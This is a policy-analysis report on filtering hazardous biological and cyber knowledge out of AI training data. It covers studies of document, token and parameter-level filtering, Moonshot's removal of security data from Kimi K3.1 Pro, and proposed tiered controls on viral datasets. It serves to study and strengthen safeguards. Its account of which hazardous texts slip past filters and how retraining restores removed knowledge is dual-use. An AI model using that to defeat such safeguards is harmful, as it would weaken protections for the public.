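**Document A**, the virology article, would almost certainly contain two of the listed terms, so the strong filter would delete it. The classifier would probably flag it too, because it was trained on similar papers. The article's free licence makes no difference. A reworded version would probably be removed too, since a summary would need much of the same technical vocabulary and the classifier's training included rewritten papers. A translation would be more likely to pass the filters.

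The filter would probably remove B, the chapter on laboratory technique, whether the developer pirated or licensed it. Microbiology textbooks use many of the listed terms, and one suspicious passage is enough for the classifier to reject a document. If the developer stored the textbook as a single file, the filter could remove the entire book because of one chapter.

C, the hobbyist's post, would stay because the word list is about biology and the post is about chemistry. The classifier wouldn't help even if the post reached it, because the team used texts on chemistry and computer attacks as examples of harmless material. That was sensible in an experiment on biology, but C contains the only explicit instructions among the four documents. A developer would need a separate filter for each kind of weapon, each with its own examples, and each would produce its own false positives.

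The result for D, the unpublished table of measurements, is hard to predict. If a developer obtained the table and its headings contained two listed terms, the strong filter would delete it. The weak filter's decision could depend on the classifier, which was trained mainly on prose and might not recognise columns of numbers. If the headings were only codes, the table would pass the word list and never reach the classifier.

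## How model developers filter pretraining data

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and built for research. Frontier model developers have also experimented with keeping hazardous knowledge out of their models, and most say they filter their training data to some extent. They have published much more about these experiments than about the filtering they do for their products.

### Anthropic's choice of classifier

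Anthropic's main study appeared in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. Much of the work went into choosing a classifier, and the candidates differed greatly in cost:

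- a small language model, fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful
- a pair of models, one of them specialised in hazardous text, on the theory that a document is probably hazardous if the specialist finds it much easier to predict
- a simple program that looks at words and pairs of words
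- a list of hazardous names, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude write some. Claude wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and the harmless ones by answering ordinary questions about biology and chemistry. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

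Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned the corpus with the small model. Flagging documents with the name list as well made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet as a second step produced a model that scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. Adding the classifier with the best test score therefore made the filter worse, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify filters on a standard set of examples.

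The small model worked better alone. The team trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The team found no significant loss on general academic questions, prose, code or ordinary science, though the mathematics results were noisy.

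The filter had a real but small effect on a model that already knew little about the subject. Chen and colleagues checked samples of the flagged text and found that they matched what the filter was meant to catch. This suggests few false positives but can't show how much the filter missed. They didn't report what share of the corpus they removed, and they left the question of whether retraining would restore the knowledge to future work.

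Unlike the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, their filter also screens for text about chemical weapons, so it would have a good chance of catching document C, the hobbyist's post.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models, tested a classifier that judges each token separately. They wanted to avoid discarding good text along with bad passages. They were also motivated partly by GPT-2, a 2019 model that had learned some French from scattered phrases in English pages, which suggests that a model can learn from very short passages.

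Once the classifier has marked the unwanted tokens, developers can use loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still sees the marked tokens as context for the rest of the page, but it isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this breaks up the sentences.

Deciding which tokens to mark is difficult because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the page is about medicine or computers. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features and describes each in words. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked related neighbouring tokens, so that they captured the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. They then trained a much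 smaller classifier to reproduce these labels with less compute.

The study's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities. The study therefore used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and biology as a proxy for related knowledge worth keeping. It compared token and document filters of varying strictness. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filters caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge.

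The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute of their largest document-filtered model to predict medical papers equally well, and less than a 7,000th of the compute of their largest token-filtered model.

The figure of 7,000 is weaker evidence than the medical exam results. In models trained this way, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used around 900 times as much as the smallest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model in the study. Predicting medical papers is also a test that favours token filtering, which directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to guessing, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside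 biology and medicine. Their written answers to everyday health questions were often confidently wrong or repetitive.

Retraining restores the knowledge much faster than one might expect from the ratio of 7,000. Rathi and Radford compared the filters with a form of unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a subject. To catch up, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model, and the one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Relative to the compute spent on pretraining, however, larger models needed less retraining to catch up, whichever method the developer had used. This is compatible with *DETER*, which found that filtering alone became no more durable as models grew. Filtering can therefore set a larger model back further without making the lost knowledge proportionately harder to restore.

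In the experiment, token removal made it easier to train models to refuse questions about the removed subject. After identical training to refuse medical questions, models with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained on document-filtered data refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the method can't support fine distinctions within the removed subject, and the filtered models were indeed poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

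When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in label errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but then the model needs more compute to recover the useful knowledge that the filter also removed.

Textbook chapter B would benefit most from token filtering, which could hide the passages on hazardous technique and keep the rest. A document filter might delete the whole book. But Rathi and Radford warn that classifiers are hard to get right for dual-use text. A chapter on laboratory technique is a typical case, because it may have no clear boundary between the passages a student needs and those that worry a security specialist.

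### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Every filter misses something, and large models can learn from a few missed examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, intended to reduce the effect of these misses. The model trains on the hazardous text, but the method steers what it learns from that text into a small set of parameters that the developer can later delete.

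At each training step, a model normally adjusts all its parameters a little to predict the current text better. Under this method, which Shilov and colleagues call selective gradient masking, the developer reserves some parameters for the unwanted subject and treats text in three ways:

1. If a classifier is confident that a text is hazardous, training adjusts only the reserved parameters.
2. If it is confident that a text is harmless, training switches off the reserved parameters, so the model learns to manage without them.
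3. The remaining text, often most of the corpus, trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Hazardous text that the classifier missed ends up unlabelled in the third group. This text also mainly adjusts the reserved parameters, rather than the rest of the model, because by then those parameters are already the best at the unwanted subject.

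Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The share that leaked through was smaller in larger models, but this was the largest model they tested.

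In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. They compared the new method with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the new method left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. It also kept some of the knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strict filter lost.

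The new method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability, while *Deep Ignorance*'s filter added less than 1%. The new method was also no more resistant to retraining than the strict filter, since both models relearned the missing biology from 92 million tokens. The model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million tokens, and the one that had undergone unlearning needed only 13 million.

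This method would give a developer two models from one training run. The developer could let vetted scientists use the complete model, which retains what it learned from virology article A, and give everyone else the version with the reserved parameters deleted. Rathi and Radford suggest achieving the same result by filtering the data first, then training the model further on the dual-use material for trusted users. Either way, the developer has a hazardous model on its servers and must guard it against theft. A law that banned hazardous text from training would rule out both approaches, even if the public version contained none of the hazardous knowledge.

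Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for WMDP scores to be informative, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. They also expect that, as with filtering, a model could still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has tried removing hazardous data from the training of a far larger model. Its open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In October 2026, Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and reported how leaving security-related data out of part of the model's training affected its hacking ability.

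Moonshot noticed that this ability rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

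It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores, including one for a rival open-weight model:

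| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

With the security data, the new model scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. These scores may understate the effect because each model gets three attempts at a task. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 13% for the older Kimi model, 43% for the new one without the security data, and 54% for the new one with it. By that measure, removing the data would have undone a bit over a quarter of the gain, which still leaves most of it.

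Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company. By its own figures it succeeded, because the cut brought its model from above DeepSeek's to below it, and Moonshot considers the model weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But this standard is relative, so the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A model that can exploit four in five recent flaws is dangerous even if other models are more capable.

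The experiment removed security material only from the later training data, so it doesn't test pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means the model started with whatever K3 had learned about security from its original corpus. Filtering that corpus as well might have reduced the score much further. The classifier or search that Moonshot used may also have missed some security material.

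Even so, the result is hard to explain without general coding ability. K3 already had the knowledge from its original corpus but solved only a third of the tasks. Further training on data with most of the obvious security material removed raised this to 81%. Most likely, a model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, finding errors and working through long tasks also gets better at exploiting flaws.

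### How far cyber differs from biology

Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biological weapons, because an attacker's target usually comes with most of the information needed to attack it. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code, so it resembles the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* that the filter failed. Working with a virus, by contrast, takes information that doesn't come with it, and much of that information exists only because someone ran an experiment and wrote it up.

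A model can also learn hacking through practice, because a program can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach the skill without any text about hacking. A model can't test a change to a virus this way, because somebody has to do the laboratory work, which may take weeks. Removing documents should therefore reduce a model's abilities more in biology than in hacking, since it has fewer other ways to learn biology.

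Hazardous knowledge also overlaps more with useful work in cybersecurity than in biology. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing general coding data would presumably reduce hacking ability much more, but it would also ruin the model for its main purpose. The problem is milder in biology, since most chatbot users would never notice if the model knew less virology.

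The contrast between biology and cyber may partly reflect which experiments have been run. The encouraging results come from small models trained on filtered text from the start, while the discouraging one comes from a huge model that had some data removed late in training. Model size or the timing of filtering might explain the difference as well as subject does. If a frontier-sized model trained without hazardous biology text still answered dangerous questions by reasoning from basic science, biology would look much more like cyber. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they also worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

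Moonshot's filter would keep all four sample documents because none of them is about hacking, the subject of the company's announcement. A developer can filter its data for one danger without filtering for another.

### What companies say they do

Rathi and Radford report that most frontier companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as evidence that the practice is spreading. In these documents, "filtering" refers to very different practices, only some of which concern weapons. The table separates each company's statements from its published measurements.

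| Developer | Stated practice | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for the open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) | Reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | Retrained the finished models for misuse and tested them, but gave no results for an unfiltered version |
| Google, for the open-weight Gemma 3 (2025) | Filtered for unsafe language, personal data and other sensitive data | Low scores on an internal test of weapons-related knowledge, with no unfiltered version for comparison |
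| Meta, for the open-weight Llama 3 (2024) | Removed adult sites, sites it considered harmful and sites with a lot of personal data | Tested whether the finished model helped people plan attacks, with no unfiltered version for comparison |
| Anthropic | Uses filtering, according to Shilov and colleagues | Compared filtered and unfiltered models, but only experimental ones |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Removed security-related data from later training | Compared versions with and without the data, on its own test |

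OpenAI's statement is the most specific about pretraining. But OpenAI's tests can't show what the filter achieved, because a low score could also reflect the models' size or the rest of their training. The same applies to Google's low scores. Isolating a filter's effect requires a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and only Moonshot has published such a comparison for a model it released.

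Companies set out how they will manage severe risks in safety frameworks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all defined dangerous levels of capability and required adequate safeguards for models that reached them. They left the choice of safeguards largely to the company, as the EU's Code of Practice does, and none made a pretraining filter a condition of release.

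A company can also redefine how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new threshold seems harder to meet, so a model might need fewer safeguards than under the old one.

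The bioweapon filters in that headline are classifiers that screen conversations while people use a model, not filters on the training corpus. Companies that run models on their own servers rely heavily on these classifiers, which they can update more easily than a corpus and adjust to exempt vetted users. But a company can run a model without them, as Anthropic did in those chats. The main reason to filter the corpus even for a closed model is that nobody can switch that filter off after training.

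### What outsiders can check

Open weights allow the most thorough tests of a finished model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. With them, anyone with enough computers could test the model the same way and retrain it to see how quickly the lost ability returns.

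Such tests could show how good K3.1 Pro is at hacking. Confirming that removing the data lowered its score by 9.5 points would require Moonshot to share the version trained with that data. Outsiders also can't search the original corpus for hazardous text. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published K3's weights and code but only a description of how it collected the training data.

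Closed models are harder to examine. An outsider who asks one a dangerous question and gets no answer can't easily tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or had its reply blocked by a classifier. Testers could learn much about the corpus only if the company gave them a version without refusals or classifiers. The company's documents may not help either. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out company secrets and details that could help attackers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises in its newer policy to produce risk reports covering its safeguards every three to six months and to work towards outside review of them.

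Some secrecy is justified, because a precise list of what a filter removes would help people look for that material. But a company could, without that risk, publish the share of text its filter removed, an estimate of the filter's recall on real documents, and the scores of two small models, one trained with the filter and one without. Training one such model at the scale used in *Deep Ignorance* probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The results would show whether the filter works in small models, though they wouldn't prove that it works in a frontier model.

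Developers' claims about filtering are easiest to check when they publish their data. Olmo 3's training data is public, for example, but its web filters don't target weapons content, and the companies that say they filter out such content keep their corpora private.

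## Restricting viral data at its source: ESM3, Evo 2 and the Biosecurity Data Levels

Text filters are of little use for document D, the unpublished table of measurements on pathogen variants, because the table is mostly numbers. Specialised biological models, which predict the shape of a protein, the effect of a mutation or the next stretch of a genome, learn from this kind of material. Some of the data they need exists in a single laboratory or will come from experiments that nobody has run, so a government could restrict it before any developer collects it, which is no longer possible for most hazardous text.

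### Why biological models need particular data

The rules of biology are mostly unknown, as the National Academies point out, so models have to learn patterns from large datasets. A chess program can instead learn by playing against itself, because programmers know all the rules of the game. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold needed about 150,000 known protein structures before it could predict hundreds of millions of others, according to the Harvard biosecurity report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026).

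They divide the data into three kinds. Sequences give the order of the building blocks in DNA or a protein, and structures give a protein's shape. Functional data records what a sequence or structure does, such as how a mutation changes a virus's ability to enter a cell.

Sequences are plentiful, and anyone can get them from public databases such as GenBank. Functional data is much scarcer because it has to come from experiments. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, notes that good datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Data on viruses is particularly sparse. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of tests for models of viral proteins, counts only 24 datasets on viruses of animals, plants and similar organisms among 217 sets of laboratory measurements. Most of those 24 concern influenza A, HIV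 or the virus that causes COVID-19.

Restrictions work better on scarce data than on published text, which often exists in many copies. If a laboratory has the only copy of a table, withholding it keeps the information private, at least until another laboratory repeats the experiment or a model can infer the results from other data.

### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

Some developers already choose to leave viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of ESM3, its protein model, without viral proteins. Evo 2 is a genome model whose largest version was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those that infect bacteria.

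Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 became noticeably worse on virus-related tests. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well viruses that infect people still function after a mutation, a property called fitness.

The Evo 2 result is harder to interpret, because a poor score shows the effect of the exclusion only when compared with the score of a similar model that had the data. Many models do badly on dangerous viruses anyway. According to *ViroGym*, protein models tested on 45 sets of virus measurements in an earlier benchmark, EVEREST, made unreliable predictions for more than half of the viruses that the World Health Organization (WHO) treats as priority pandemic threats. However, later training on the excluded kind of data restored some of Evo 2's ability, so the exclusion probably contributed to its poor score.

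A developer's decision to exclude data from training therefore protects an open-weight model only while that data is hard to obtain. Developers also have to guess what to exclude. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses a meaningful risk (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

### The five levels

Pannu, the law professor Doni Bloomfield and their colleagues want to supply that guidance and give it legal force. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter version of the proposal, published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists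 discussed the safety of genetic engineering. The five levels are one way to carry out that idea.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples of the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Sequences and protein structures | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
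| BDL-2 | Which hosts a virus can infect, how well it survives in the environment and whether tests detect it, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Sequences labelled with these properties, laboratory measurements | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and whether it resists immunity or treatment, for families likely to infect humans | Labelled sequences, laboratory measurements, results from animal studies | Approval of the intended use |
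| BDL-4 | What makes a variant worse than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Measurements on such variants | Screening in advance |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the holder of the data would log who used it and watch for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and watermarks, which are hidden marks that could help trace a leaked copy to its source. From BDL-3, researchers would work inside a secure environment, and the holder could plant decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them.

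Some of these tools aren't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when people edit the data, and that monitoring requires a better understanding of normal use to avoid false alarms. Simpler controls, such as verified accounts and logs, already work in many databases.

All the restricted levels concern viruses. Data on bacteria or toxins falls into BDL-0, however dangerous the organism or substance, so the levels would cover only part of the biological hazard. They would also apply only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

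The effect of a rule that covers only new data depends on how quickly the data grows. If the total amount of one kind of measurement doubled every three years, half of it would be new three years after the rule began, and seven-eighths would be new after nine years. The rule would soon cover most of what exists. It would be much less useful for sequences, since millions are already public and a few thousand more may teach a model little.

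### Borrowing from genetic privacy

The access rules resemble those for human genetic data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their traits and illnesses. Researchers must apply to a committee to see individual records. Only federal employees sit on the committee, an arrangement that the National Academies say was unpopular with scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the committee's decisions can take months, are hard to appeal and have sometimes seemed arbitrary.

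Another NIH programme, All of Us, vets each researcher rather than each request. The researcher's institution signs a contract, and the researcher takes a course, passes an exam and publishes a description of each project. The data stays on the programme's computers. Researchers can train a model there, but as of 2025 they couldn't take it away, because the programme feared losing control of the data.

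The National Academies think this restriction may make All of Us an unsuitable precedent for data that trains AI models. The restriction would be useful for hazardous data, however, because keeping the data on a secure computer offers little protection if a model trained on it leaves that computer.

For the higher Biosecurity Data Levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments. These resemble the secure processing environments of the Data Governance Act, but the checks on what leaves would cover hazard as well as privacy, for example by blocking dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. The parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside the environment.

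This would be expensive. Britain's OpenSAFELY and similar health research environments show that many scientists can work this way, but they weren't built for large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform with enough computing power, so that small laboratories can comply. User fees would cover its running costs.

The resulting models would need rules too. A framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and sets stricter requirements for users as the risk rises. Its rules are looser for access through a company's server than for downloading the whole model, because the company can watch how people use the tool and stop them.

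### Who would classify the data

An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the detailed rules. The process would have several steps:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself, or a group of its members, reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
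3. A scientist who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.
4. Researchers who want restricted data apply for access, also with a deadline and a right of appeal.

The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of government grants. The Board would be separate from NIH, since a funder may not objectively judge the risks of its own research.

Classifying data before the experiment would fix a weakness in EU open-data policy, which doesn't require anyone to consult a specialist before publishing a hazardous table. The decision would also come before any copies exist. But an experiment on an ordinary virus might reveal an unexpectedly dangerous variant, so the scientist would have to be able to raise the level later.

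The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policy on dual-use research for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which they consider too vague for non-experts. Yet they define their own levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something, which is arguably harder to judge because it requires a forecast about AI as well as biology. They see these definitions as a first draft, which the Board would turn into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same table in different levels.

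### Does a capability depend on matching data?

The levels assume that a model gains an ability mainly from data about that ability. On this view, to predict how easily a virus spreads, a model needs measurements related to spread, because cells and whole organisms are so complicated and noisy that a genome alone reveals too little. If so, a fairly small amount of functional data matters most, and BDL-3 and BDL-4 cover it.

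Bloomfield and colleagues offer a counterexample themselves. Several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and a 2025 study they cite used genome models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. If the same approach worked for human viruses, a developer could use the sequences already in public databases, and restricting functional data would achieve much less.

This is a serious problem for the proposal, but probably not yet a fatal one. Bacteriophages are relatively simple, and laboratories can test them easily. The EVEREST results suggest that current models still can't make reliable predictions for most of the human viruses that matter. Some evidence also suggests that functional data is valuable. *ViroGym* describes research in which laboratory measurements of the COVID-19 virus correlated with the worldwide success of its later lineages.

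However, EVEREST measured the models of its time. Models that learn from sequences may improve a lot, and a law meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on their staying weak.

The ESM3 and Evo 2 developers removed sequences, which mostly belong in BDL-1, the restricted level with the lightest controls. Their results therefore support restrictions at that level, where most of the data is already public. The argument for the strictest controls, which apply to functional data, is mainly theoretical.

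Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of how adding or removing specific datasets changes what a model can do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes one such test. The researchers trained 650-million-parameter protein models on a full corpus, on one without viruses that infect eukaryotes, and on one without viruses that infect humans. They then measured how well each model predicted viral sequences it hadn't seen, scoring the excluded virus families separately from the rest. This design can detect whether a filter harms predictions about viruses it was meant to spare. But it varies only the sequences, so it can't show whether functional data deserves stricter treatment.

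A legislature needn't wait for proof before restricting data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which data is risky favours precaution, because a release is often irreversible. Their argument is strongest for BDL-3 and BDL-4, which cover little data and affect few users. It is weaker for BDL-1, where even light controls would burden the many scientists who track outbreaks by comparing sequences, and would add little security. The National Academies' objection that developers would have to remove large swaths of data also applies mainly to BDL-1. It would make sense to restrict the top two levels first and leave ordinary sequences open.

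### Open science

When biologists share data, other researchers can check the results, combine them with their own and avoid repeating experiments. The National Academies recommend that US agencies create and maintain more public datasets for AI, with strong incentives for researchers to contribute. NIH has been moving toward more data sharing for two decades, partly to address published results that nobody could reproduce.

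Bloomfield and colleagues largely agree and would leave most data in BDL-0. They also argue that common standards for restricted data would improve its quality, and that developers could release open models with less worry if the data needed to misuse them were controlled. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access," but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously.

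Academic career incentives are harder to change than access rules. Stephen Turner, an academic at the University of Virginia, sits on promotion committees. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he explains that these committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a controlled release as a comparable achievement. He was discussing AI tools, but a scientist with a restricted dataset would have the same problem. A funder could help by counting a deposit in a secure environment as a publication.

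Pressure from researchers can also weaken controls. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through its own server. After criticism from scientists, it released the code and let academic researchers request the parameters. AlphaFold 3 isn't a hazardous dataset, and the original access conditions may have been too strict. But a Pathogen Data Board would face similar demands to release data, and it couldn't take the data back afterward.

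The hardest objection is that the restrictions could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because public health agencies need it quickly. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner applies this exception to early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Vaccine companies were using studies of its surface protein well before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March, and many of those studies might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

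A faster default could solve much of this. For example, the restrictions could lapse when a country reports human cases of a new virus, unless the Board objects within two days. Some false alarms would then release data unnecessarily.

The exception has another drawback, which a faster procedure would make worse. Scientists produce the most data on a virus during an outbreak, and under the exception that data stays public afterwards. Influenza A and the COVID-19 virus account for much of the functional data that *ViroGym* counts, so a large share of the most informative data on pandemic viruses might never be restricted. A government could justify that, since vaccines made from open data are nearly certain to save lives and the misuse of a model is only a possibility. But the levels would then mostly restrict data on viruses that haven't yet caused an outbreak.

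### Funding conditions

The proposal still needs a law or contract to put it into force. Funders could act fastest, by making the levels a condition of their grants. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and most data in the higher levels comes from the United States, according to the summary of the Lawfare podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). NIH also set a precedent for exceptions to openness in 2003, when it began requiring data-sharing plans for large grants but let researchers ask to be excused for biosafety or national security reasons.

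Two recent changes in US policy could have included such a condition. In the summer of 2026, the government released a new policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy covers which studies the government will support, whereas a rule on data would have to cover what happens to the results. In August, NIH (2026) also published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its existing rules on engineered genetic material to all biohazards. Comments closed on 19 October. The draft is about conducting research safely, and its stated aims don't address who may train a model on the results.

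Grant conditions don't bind a company that pays for its own experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore see them as a stopgap, like NIH's early rules on genetic engineering, which came before legislatures acted.

### A new statute

Only a statute could bind everyone, and the United States lacks a suitable one. Its law on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins covers physical possession. Judd (2026) notes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that many of their genetic sequences are in GenBank, where anyone can download them.

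American nuclear law goes much further, treating certain information about atomic weapons as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A biological version would be very hard to keep narrow, because so much of the data is dual-use. In the United States, a law that stopped scientists from publishing their own results would probably also face a free-speech challenge. Conditions on access to a government-run environment would be easier to defend.

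In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource. A government may treat data as strategic to keep it from rivals or to make it more useful to its own companies, and neither aim requires judging whether the data is hazardous. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose more specific measures. They want NIH to extend the dbGaP system to other data used for AI, Congress to require frontier developers to disclose which categories of biological data they train on, and the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some datasets. The department already restricts exports of certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly to limit the data that rival countries can produce with them.

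A European legislature would need a wider law than the existing power over "highly sensitive" public-sector data, which covers only transfers abroad.

### Database terms

Databases can set conditions on access without any new law. GISAID, which became the main source of COVID-19 genomes, requires users to register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not to share it with people outside the system. These terms exist mainly to reassure laboratories, particularly in poorer countries, that others won't use their work without credit.

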